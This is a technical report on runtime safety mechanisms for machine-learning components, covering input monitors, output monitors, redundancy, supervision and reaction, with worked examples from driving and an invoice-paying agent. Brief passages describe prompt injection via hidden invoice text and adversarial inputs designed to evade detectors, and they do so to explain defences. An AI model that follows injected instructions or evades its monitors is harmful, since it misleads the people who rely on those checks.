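# Runtime safety mechanisms for AI systems: input monitors, output monitors, redundancy, supervision and reaction

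## The five kinds of safety mechanism and the failures they guard against

Runtime safety mechanisms are the parts of a system that detect or limit the failures of an AI component during operation. The AI component is the learned model, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera pictures, and not the car around it. Training and testing beforehand make the model wrong less often. Runtime mechanisms deal with the errors that remain, for instance by discarding a bad picture or applying the brakes. The idea is older than machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes safety monitors as common in aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants. Developers now put similar mechanisms around language models.

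Most of these mechanisms belong to one of five kinds: input monitors, output monitors, redundancy, supervision and reaction. Two examples will help explain them. The first is a car in which a neural network detects obstacles in camera images and estimates their distances, and a controller uses this output to set the brakes. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car might hit them. The second is an agent (a language model with access to software tools) that reads a company's incoming invoices and can send payments from its bank account, so it might pay a fraudster.

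### Why a fallible component can be part of a safe system

Machine-learning models make mistakes at rates that safety engineers would not accept in any other critical component. An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model names the object in a photograph, according to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Established standards for safety-critical software aim for failure rates below 10⁻⁹ in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures mislabeled pictures and the second measures subsystem failures. Still, according to the report, the gap is essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

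One problem is that models favour common cases over rare ones and learn accidental patterns in their data. The National Academies report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Another is that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and conventional verification needs a specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) reviewed the methods in ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, and estimated that the lack of a specification alone rules out about half of the recommended verification and testing methods.

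A safe system is still possible, because safety and reliability are different properties. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning products, illustrates the difference with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure will be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises prevents the explosion even if the walls are thin.

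The valve works because its job is much simpler than holding gas at any pressure. Functional safety turns this into a design rule. Engineers add a protective mechanism outside the learned component, then find and remove any common cause that could disable both. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that they may then treat the learned component as not safety-related, provided they build the mechanism to the level of rigour the component would otherwise have needed. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the pattern to a model that estimates how much charge a battery holds. A simple monitor without AI doesn't have to work out the correct charge. It uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to thermal runaway, the most critical consequence of a wrong estimate.

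So the argument depends on finding a safety requirement that is easier to state and check than the task itself, and sometimes there isn't one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) discusses an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle. A laser measures distance reliably but cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything would avoid some collisions but be nearly useless. The protective mechanism then needs machine learning too, and it will make its own mistakes. If a network errs on 5 percent of pictures and the target is one undetected error per billion pictures, the monitor may miss at most one in fifty million of the network's errors.

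### Fault, error, failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, and *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024), from the car industry's software partnership AUTOSAR, restates them. A fault is a defect or disturbance in the system, which may lie dormant for years. An error is the wrong internal state that results when the system uses the faulty part. A failure occurs when the error crosses the system's boundary and the system no longer delivers its specified service.

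The chain repeats at every level, since the failure of a part is a fault in the whole that contains it. Suppose the obstacle detector's training pictures included almost no wheelchair users. That gap is a fault. When a wheelchair user appears, the network computes misleading internal values (an error) and reports an empty road (a failure of the AI component). For the car, the false report is a fault that produces a wrong map of the road ahead. If nothing intervenes, the car fails to brake. Runtime mechanisms break the chain between the component's failure and the car's. Salay and Czarnecki describe fault tolerance as living with faults and preventing them from causing failures.

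Learned models fit this vocabulary a little awkwardly. AUTOSAR wrote its guidance mainly for random faults, such as failing hardware, and left design faults to the development process. A network's mistakes are more like design faults, because the same picture will usually produce the same wrong answer. A network can also miss a pedestrian without anything having broken. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but meet a situation they can't handle.

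### Five classes of failure

The oldest class of failure is hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, dead pixels in the camera, or a processor that stops responding. They can occur in any computer, and the methods for detecting them are mature.

Only learned components make errors on familiar inputs. A network may miss an ordinary pedestrian on a clear day, or an agent may copy the account number wrongly from an invoice in the usual format. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls the rate of such mistakes generalization error and defines it as R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], the probability that model h gives an answer other than the true label y when input x comes from the same distribution as the training data. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so developers estimate the rate on test examples kept out of training.

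Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network's training labels include no category for dogs, so any answer the network gives will be wrong. In other cases the content is familiar but its appearance has changed, as in fog, or the object belongs to a known category but has an odd form, like an overturned truck. A backup sensor or noise removal may help when the image is degraded, but neither helps the network recognize the overturned truck.

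*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) argues that detecting unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs is at best a rough proxy for detecting errors, because models often handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. A good deal of research on monitoring has equated the two. The paper adds that inputs that trigger a model's built-in defects are hardest to find when they look entirely normal.

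In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the input to cause the failure. Stickers on a stop sign can make a network report a speed limit. An invoice can contain hidden text instructing the agent to pay a different account (prompt injection). Attacks need their own class because the attacker may adapt to the defences, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors.

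The remaining failure is use outside the conditions a system was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). A driving system meant for freeways in daylight and good weather is outside its ODD on a country lane at night, and an agent set up to pay domestic suppliers is outside its ODD when someone asks it to run the payroll. The designers specify the ODD, whereas "in distribution" refers to the training data, so the two can differ. An overturned truck on a sunny freeway is inside the driving system's ODD but may be unlike anything in the training data.

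### The five kinds of mechanism

An input monitor checks the data given to the AI component before the system relies on the component's answer. In the car, it might reject frames blurred by mud on the lens. Around the payment agent, it might scan each invoice for text addressed to a language model. It does not check the answer itself, so a sharp, ordinary picture of a pedestrian will pass even if the network then misses the pedestrian.

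Output monitors check whether the model's answer can be trusted. They may use the model's stated confidence, its internal activity, or how well the answer fits earlier ones. If the detector reports a pedestrian in ten successive frames and nothing in the eleventh, the eleventh answer is suspect. If the agent extracts a total of 4,100 dollars from an invoice whose lines add up to 1,400, that total is also suspect. These monitors mainly let the system give no answer instead of a wrong one. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, found that classifiers with such a reject option mainly turn many misclassifications into rejections, which the surrounding system may handle easily, rather than produce more correct answers.

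A monitor's purpose, rather than the part of the system it reads, determines whether it is an input or output monitor. Many detectors read the network's internal activations. Such a detector is an input monitor if it is meant to detect unfamiliar images, and an output monitor if it is meant to predict wrong answers. Dario and colleagues separate OOD monitoring from what they call out-of-model-scope monitoring on much the same basis, but note that the techniques often overlap.

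Redundancy means giving the same task to two or more channels and comparing or combining the results. A radar channel can report an object thirty metres ahead while the camera network reports a clear road, and the disagreement exposes an error that neither channel shows alone. For the agent, two models from different developers could each extract the account number. The channels have to differ in ways that make them unlikely to share the same errors. Two copies of one network on two processors will reveal a hardware fault, but they will misread the same picture in the same way, which is a common-mode failure.

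Supervision keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, whatever the AI component outputs. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) describes a monitor that observes behaviour, checks it against safety properties drawn from requirements or a hazard analysis, and intervenes when one is violated. The car's supervisor could brake when the stopping distance at the current speed gets too close to the gap measured by a laser, which would guard against the detector overestimating the distance. The agent's supervisor could be a few lines of ordinary code that block any payment above a cap or to a payee missing from an approved list, so that even a successful prompt injection couldn't send money to a stranger's account.

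Reaction is what the system does after an alarm, such as rejecting the answer, switching to another channel, slowing down or stopping. It doesn't detect failures itself, but every detector depends on it. If the output monitor correctly flags the vanished pedestrian and the car only discards the answer, the car continues at the same speed with less information, so the reaction must include slowing down. Reacting is easier for the payment agent, because it can hold a doubtful transfer until a clerk has looked at it. But it must do this before the transfer goes out, since money sent to a fraudster may be unrecoverable.

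Standards of good practice treat detection and reaction as a pair. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) asks developers to show that monitoring will reveal dangerous misbehaviour and that an acceptable response will follow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and similar machines, recommends specifying a signal, a threshold, a response and a deadline for every monitored condition. It also recommends specifying what happens when the monitor itself fails, since monitors can fail because of stale data, bad thresholds or floods of alerts.

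### Is the answer right, or is the behaviour safe?

Output monitors and supervision are easy to confuse because both can block the AI component's output. An output monitor checks whether an answer is likely to be right, while supervision checks whether the resulting behaviour is safe. A wrong answer can still lead to safe behaviour, and behaviour can be unsafe even when the answer is right.

Output monitors and supervision catch different failures. If the detector labels a parked van as a truck, an output monitor should flag the error, but the supervisor doesn't need to act because the car will keep its distance either way. Or the agent may correctly read a genuine invoice for 90,000 dollars when paying it today would empty the account. An output monitor would find no error, but a spending cap would stop the payment. Supervision also misses many wrong answers. For example, a payment of 300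 dollars to the wrong supplier breaks no limit if that supplier is on the approved list.

Supervision is attractive because it doesn't depend on what caused a failure. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that keeps an AI component's output inside a predefined safe envelope however novel the input is, and the same check would apply after a hardware fault or an attack. But the check can fail if the information it relies on is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors are often built on the assumption that the perceived state of the world is correct. If the car's supervisor gets its distances from the same camera network, a pedestrian the network misses will also be missing from the supervisor's data, and every limit will appear satisfied.

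### Where the catalogue comes from

Most of these ideas were in the first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, before deep learning reached production cars. Salay and Czarnecki examine how two tables in Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, apply to machine learning. The error-detection table lists range checks of input and output data, plausibility checks, detection of data errors, an external monitoring facility, control flow monitoring (checking that the program's steps run in the right order) and diverse software design. The error-handling table lists static recovery mechanisms such as repeating a computation, graceful degradation, independent parallel redundancy and correcting codes for data. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the risk, graded from A to D. Graceful degradation is the only error-handling method it highly recommends at level C, and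 at level D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

Some of these methods carry over to learned components better than others. Range checks and control flow monitoring work as before. Plausibility checks, detection of data errors and external monitoring need at least a partial specification, and can check only what it covers. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that a pedestrian must be less than eight feet tall. When the network's confidence is low, the system can fall back on treating every object below that height as a pedestrian. This rule is crude and would be absurd as the main detector, but it is cautious and still rules out taller objects.

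Later documents divide the field differently. They include ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and ISO's specification for cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Surveys of machine-learning monitors tend to sort by type of error or by where the monitor attaches to the model. The five kinds combine these schemes. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a similar general pattern, with an input guard, a monitoring component, redundant models with voting, and a supervisor that can override the AI. For language models, *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI, has a simpler scheme of input and output monitoring. The matches below are approximate.

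| Mechanism | ISO 26262 Part 6 (2011) | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Ferreira and colleagues | *Safety Cases* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Range checks of input; detection of data errors | Detection | Monitors on the model's input | Input monitoring |
| Output monitor | Range checks of output; plausibility checks | Detection | Monitors on the model's internals or output | No separate term |
| Redundancy | Diverse software design; independent parallel redundancy | Redundancy, ensembles and diversity | No separate term | No separate term |
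| Supervision | External monitoring facility | Supervision with constraints | Traditional safety monitors on system decisions | Output monitoring |
| Reaction | Graceful degradation; static recovery | Switching | Recovery | Blocking an action or shutting the system down |

Two of the mismatches can confuse a reader who moves between fields. *Safety Cases* uses "output monitoring" for stopping an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions, which this report calls supervision. Salay and Czarnecki classify the safety envelope, in which a conventional program guarantees safety while the learned model optimizes within the limits, as independent parallel redundancy. The envelope also belongs with supervision because, although the program and the model run in parallel, they do different jobs and there is no second answer to compare with the first.

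## Input monitors: checking what the AI component is given

The simplest input monitors need no statistics. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a laser distance of minus three metres. A freshness check compares the time stamp on each reading with the system clock and rejects readings that are too old. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels six metres in 200 milliseconds, so a camera that keeps resending its last good frame is dangerous even though the picture looks perfect. An integrity check detects data that changed in transit. The sensor sends a checksum, a short number computed from the data, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. The payment agent can similarly reject an invoice with a due date in 1926 or a digital signature that doesn't match the supplier's.

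These checks are still needed alongside more elaborate detectors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight statistical detectors on data from a simulated moon lander, with nine kinds of anomaly. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, but the results for delayed observations needed careful interpretation. One likely reason is that a delayed reading is a normal reading from a moment earlier. Checking its time stamp would reveal the delay immediately.

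A valid checksum shows that an image arrived intact, but not that it was usable, so developers also set limits on image quality. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, describe a Renault factory where a model classifies photographs of welds as compliant or not. They altered test images to find where the model's performance dropped sharply, then used the results to set limits on brightness and blur. LNE, an independent testing body, tried the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught 99 percent of the dark images, all of the overexposed ones, and 90 to 96 percent of those with motion blur, but 21 to 32 percent of its alarms were false, depending on the image defect. LNE scored each alarm by how degraded the image was, so these figures don't show how many of the model's mistakes the monitor would have stopped.

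### Is the system inside its design domain?

A sharp, well-lit image can still come from a place where the system shouldn't be operating. A design-domain monitor compares measured conditions, such as position, speed and weather, with the limits in the operational design domain (ODD). It usually consists of explicit rules, which engineers can verify with ordinary methods.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such a monitor on a drone standing in for an air taxi. An onboard network looked for people on the landing pad. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, with the camera tilted by up to 45 degrees. The network's ODD was narrower: altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and tilts up to 10 degrees. People appear as only a few pixels at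 higher altitudes, and higher speeds can blur the image. The team chose these limits based on the available training data and engineering judgement. The last 20 metres of a landing therefore lie outside the network's ODD, so the check for people has to happen earlier.

Fixed limits on each condition may not be enough. Torens and colleagues quote the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition of an ODD, which allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. A drone might need a lower speed limit at dusk, when the camera's longer exposure makes blur worse.

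The monitor must also be able to measure every condition on the list. Dario and colleagues define an ODD for a system that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The ODD requires daylight and no fog, but their monitor checks only the aircraft's position and attitude because the dataset contains no weather information.

Robotaxis show how hard it is to write the list. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo stated that its system handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was extending the system to snowier weather. In November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It had already issued a recall over a flaw that let its cars drive through flooded roads (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of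 Robotaxis*). A system that can drive in rain may still fail in deep water on the road, so standing water needs a separate limit and a sensor that can measure it.

An alarm at the boundary may also come too late, since a car can avoid a flooded street more easily than it can leave one. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a framework for learning monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

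### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A list of conditions cannot cover every unusual input, such as an overturned truck. Statistical detectors instead learn from the training data what normal inputs look like. They score how unfamiliar each new input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

One such score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. If developers train it only on normal pictures, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy is the score. The score can detect changes in content that simple image statistics miss. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the autoencoder may rebuild a picture well even though the guarded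 network gives a wrong output for it.

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of each training picture, which are numbers that describe its content. It then measures the distance from a new picture's features to the closest stored set, or to the closest few. This method needs no assumption about how the training data are distributed, but storing and searching a large training set takes memory and time.

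Mahalanobis distance needs only a summary of the training data. It measures how far an input x lies from the average μ, taking into account how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. For a classifier, developers often compute the distance to the average of each class and use the smallest.

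Suppose a developer describes each street picture by its brightness and an edge score, which rises with the number of sharp outlines. In the training data, brightness averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the edge score averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so the variances are 400 and 100. Brighter pictures usually have higher edge scores, and the correlation of 0.9 gives a covariance of 180. Simple range checks accept values within two standard deviations of the average, which are brightness from 60 to 140 and edge scores from 30 to 70.

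Now the camera delivers a picture with brightness 130 and edge score 35, as it might in daytime fog. Both values pass the range checks. The picture differs from the average by 30 and −15, so

D² = [100 × 30² − 2 × 180 × 30 × (−15) + 400 × (−15)²] / 7,600 = 45

and D is about 6.7. If the training data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, 99 percent of them have a distance below 3.03, so a detector with that threshold flags the picture. A picture with brightness 130 and edge score 65 is just as far from the average on each feature, but its distance is only 1.5. Bright pictures with many edges are common in the training data, whereas bright pictures with few edges are not.

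Some practical monitors skip this step. Dario and colleagues measure a picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of disorder) and edges, and reject the picture if any of these values falls among the most extreme in the training data. Their monitor is easy to understand, but because it checks each property separately, it can miss odd combinations like the one above.

### Outside the domain, the training data or the model's scope

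Dario and colleagues distinguish three regions in the space of possible inputs: the ODD, the training distribution and the model's scope, which contains the inputs the model answers correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines this scope as the set of all x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one.

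Detecting a violation of the operational design domain (ODD) requires checking the operating conditions. Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD threat" for an unfamiliar input inside the ODD, where the system is supposed to work but its training may not have prepared it. Monitors can look for both problems before the model runs. Errors on familiar inputs, however, depend on the particular model. Retraining changes the model's scope, meaning the inputs it handles correctly, even if the ODD and the data stay the same.

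The table applies these distinctions to a driving system designed for freeways in daylight.

| Input and result | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Inside the model's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car in sunshine, detected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary car in sunshine, missed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overturned truck in sunshine, detected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overturned truck in sunshine, missed | Yes | No | No |
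| Car on a country lane at night, missed | No | No | No |

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD, because developers should collect data to match the intended conditions. Real datasets can include data from outside the ODD. Only about 64 percent of the runway training images fell within their ODD, and they removed the rest. The terminology isn't settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features its answer should rely on, even if the answer is right.

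Guérin and colleagues show that an input's unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to whether a network will misclassify it. They brightened pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave them to a network that classified 93.7 percent of the originals correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4 percent at twice the brightness and 37.9 percent at four times. But the network still recognized a cat in one of the most heavily brightened pictures, and it labeled a frog in an unaltered picture as a ship. A detector that rejected all brightened pictures and accepted all originals would have rejected the cat, which the network got right, and accepted the frog, which it got wrong. It is also unclear how bright a picture must be before it counts as out of distribution.

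They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known labels of 27 unfamiliar datasets, each mixed with familiar images, and counted how many of two networks' errors it would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7 percent of the errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on adversarial attacks and altered images, and for altered images it also rejected many correct answers. Better OOD detection alone cannot remove these errors, so a designer should test an input monitor on the model's actual mistakes.

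### Setting the alarm threshold

Developers often set the threshold using only familiar data. They run the detector on pictures kept out of training and choose the threshold that accepts 95 percent of them. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5 percent, but it doesn't show how many dangerous inputs will get through.

Developers can instead tune a monitor's threshold on data that includes examples of the threats they expect. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* with 24 monitors and nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. Their monitors read the guarded network's features or outputs, but choosing a threshold for an input monitor poses the same problem. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat that later appeared. Adding a mixture of other threats didn't reliably help. When the threat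 wasn't known in advance, tuning on familiar data alone worked best, with the threshold set to balance the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers accepted.

Having to tune an input monitor for a particular threat is a problem, because the monitor's main purpose is to catch what nobody foresaw. If developers know a threat well enough to tune for it, they can often add examples of it to the model's training data instead. Published results are also probably too optimistic when the researchers tuned the monitor on the threat they tested.

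The measure used to set a monitor's threshold also matters. Dang and colleagues first optimized the F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold was so strict that the monitor rejected every input.

A good threshold can stop working when conditions drift. Suppose dirt on the lens lowers the brightness of every picture in the earlier example by 20 units but leaves the edge scores unchanged. With the threshold still at 3.03, about 29 percent of ordinary pictures now raise an alarm, up from 1 percent. Cleaning the lens solves this case, but a change of season or a new camera may require new limits. Kaakai and Raffi recommend a separate offline process that collects operating data, looks for drift and adjusts the monitor.

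Adjusting the monitor without checking the network is risky. Refitting the monitor to winter pictures will stop the alarms, but it won't make the network better at recognizing pedestrians in snow. Developers should first label a sample of the new pictures and measure the network's accuracy on them.

### Recent results on driving images

A detector's performance depends heavily on its features. Many detectors use features from the network they guard, which learned only what its own task required. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from the familiar classes, with an AUROC of 0.537 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped,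 and no distance formula can recover information that the features don't contain.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, avoided this by taking features from large vision models trained on much more varied images. Their monitor uses nothing from the driving network. They fitted it to street scenes, mainly from the Cityscapes dataset, and tested it on several kinds of unfamiliar picture. The best version combined the image encoder of the Grounding DINO model with a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common a set of features is in the training data. The table shows how many unfamiliar pictures this version wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

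| Unfamiliar pictures | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road (Lost and Found) | 16% |
| Objects inserted by computer (Bravo-Synobj) | 2% |
| Light artificial fog (Foggy Cityscapes) | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog (Foggy Cityscapes) | 0% |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 35% |
| Real snow (ACDC) | 4% |
| Indian streets (Indian Driving Dataset) | 0% |

These results are strong for the field. On Lost and Found, the best of seven earlier detectors, all of which used data from the driving network, wrongly accepted 43 percent. But the new monitor missed about a third of the pictures with light fog or real rain. It detected artificial raindrops on the lens almost perfectly, so a developer who tested only with those would have overestimated how well it handles rain.

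False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A camera taking 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If one frame in a thousand shows an unfamiliar hazard and the monitor performs as it did on Lost and Found, it will catch about 91 of the 108 unfamiliar frames and raise about 5,400 false alarms. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the alarms will come in bursts, but a car that braked for each burst would be unusable. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards.

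Keser and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict errors. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene, ran them on the Indian pictures, and kept only the pictures that the monitor rated most familiar. With one of the networks, discarding all but the most familiar quarter raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions only from 43.6 to 49.4 percent. Familiarity therefore carries some information about errors, but the monitor is much better at detecting that a street is in India than at detecting that the network will mislabel it. At the usual 95 percent threshold, the monitor would have rejected practically all the Indian pictures, including those the network handled well.

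### Detecting adversarial inputs

An adversarial change to an input may be visible, such as black lines painted on a road to imitate a lane marking, or too small for a person to notice. The detectors above may miss small changes because these can leave brightness, edges and similar properties almost the same.

Some specialized detectors test how stable the model's answer is. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes one that measures an input's robustness radius, roughly the size of the smallest change that would alter the answer. An attacker trying to keep the change small often stops soon after the answer flips, which leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, adversarial images had much smaller radii than correctly classified ones. Another detector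 transforms the image and compares the model's outputs before and after.

Other detectors look for contradictions in the scene. One in the same survey uses a network that estimates both the distance and the type of object at every pixel. In an ordinary street scene, a car's outline should appear in the same place in the picture, the distance map and the object map. An attack may disturb one of them without changing the others to match. The detector's developers tested it on Cityscapes and KITTI, another driving dataset, against several attacks. The detector also uses the network's outputs, but it counts as an input monitor here because its purpose is to detect a manipulated picture.

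An attacker who knows about these detectors can try to get around them. To pass the robustness test, the attacker can push the picture further past the boundary, which increases its radius but requires a larger change. To pass the consistency test, the attacker can try to alter all the outlines together. Evaluations that use only standard attacks therefore tend to overestimate the protection, and a fair evaluation has to include attacks designed to evade the detector.

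## Output monitors: checking an answer before it is used

During operation, an output monitor has no correct answer to compare the output with, so each check relies on a property that right answers usually have and wrong ones often lack.

### Plausibility rules

Some answers are impossible whatever the picture shows. If a camera takes 30 frames per second and the detector moves a pedestrian two metres sideways between one frame and the next, the pedestrian would have to be running at 60 metres per second. The payment agent can use a similar rule. Many bank account numbers include check digits computed from the other digits, so a few lines of code can detect most copying errors. This check won't detect a fraudster's account number, because its check digits are valid.

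Rules written by hand tend to miss exceptions. Salay and Czarnecki's example, a height limit of eight feet for a pedestrian, fails for a child on a tall adult's shoulders. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, took their rules from the labels in the training data instead. They divided the image into regions and recorded which regions each type of object passed through in consecutive frames, and how large it was in each.

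Suppose two cars in the training data move from region 3 to region 6. One has size 2.8 in region 3 and 2.9 in region 6, and the other has size 2.7 and then 3.0. The monitor stores a range of 2.7 to 2.8 for region 3, followed by 2.9 to 3.0 for region 6. If the detector later reports a car with size 2.8 in region 3 and 3.2 in region 6, the monitor flags an abnormal size. It flags an abnormal location if a car takes a path that no car took in training, and an abnormal loss if a car disappears where none did in training.

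An object that breaks a learned rule may still be real. For example, a pedestrian lying in the road has an unusual shape and position, and a car that discarded the detection as implausible would run the person over. When a plausibility monitor flags an obstacle, it is therefore better for the car to be cautious than to discard the detection.

A physical model can replace the training labels. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a check for the moments before a crash. The check computes the radar reflections that another vehicle should produce if the model has predicted its position, size and heading correctly. It then compares these with the measured reflections using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the effort needed to move one set of points onto the other. A large distance means the predicted vehicle doesn't fit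 the radar data.

### Consistency over time

Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that flags when an object vanishes from a detector's output for a thirtieth of a second and comes back, since real objects don't do this. They describe another for production lines, where parts pass the camera at regular intervals, so the monitor can predict where each one should be.

Objects don't change type either, but an ordinary tracking program may hide a change of label because it usually links only objects of the same class. If the detector calls a car a van, the tracker records that a car has disappeared and a van has appeared. Chen and colleagues removed the class labels, linked the objects by position, and then restored the labels to see whether they matched. Because vehicles close together can cause wrong links and false alarms, the monitor links each object to every nearby candidate and raises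 an alarm only if none has the right class. On KITTI, with the common detector Faster R-CNN, their size, location and class checks filtered out problematic predictions with a success rate of 84 percent, at about 20 frames per second.

A single odd frame is weak evidence, so some monitors combine evidence over many frames. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) does this with an e-process, a running score that starts at 1. Each frame multiplies the score by a factor, which is above 1 if the tracking looks poor and below 1 if it looks good. The designer chooses the factors so that the score doesn't grow on average while the tracker is working. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is then at most 1 percent, however long the video runs. If each bad frame doubles the score, seven in a row raise it from 1 to 128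 and trigger the alarm. In tests on two families of trackers and four video benchmarks, false alarms stayed within bounds and delays were short. But the monitor could detect a failure late, or miss it, when the tracking got worse slowly.

All of these checks miss errors that stay the same over time. If a network mistakes a stopped truck for part of the background in every frame, its outputs are consistent, so the checks don't flag the error.

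### Confidence and entropy

Most classifiers supply a measure of their own certainty. The last layer produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest confidence monitor treats these numbers as probabilities and rejects the answer if the largest one is below a threshold, such as 0.9. Entropy takes the whole set of probabilities into account and measures how widely they are spread:

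H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a network sorts road users into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. For one picture it gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, so

H = 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.02 × 5.644 + 0.01 × 6.644 = 0.22 bits

For another it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so

H = 0.40 × 1.322 + 0.35 × 1.515 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.56 bits

The maximum for three classes is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the second prediction is close to a blind guess. A monitor with a threshold of 1 bit accepts the first prediction and rejects the second.

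Entropy can distinguish predictions that have the same largest probability. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give 1 bit, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.5 bits. But if the car brakes the same way for pedestrians and cyclists, an even split between those two is harmless, and the designer should add their probabilities before computing the entropy.

### Confidently wrong answers and calibration

Softmax divides all the probability among the classes the network was trained on. If a dog, which isn't one of those classes, crosses the road and something about it raises the pedestrian score far above the others, the network will output "pedestrian" with a probability close to 1. The entropy will be close to 0, so using it instead of confidence doesn't help. The same happens with a familiar object if the network has learned a misleading cue. Training teaches the network to give high scores to the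 right classes, and usually includes nothing that would lower its confidence on kinds of objects missing from the training data.

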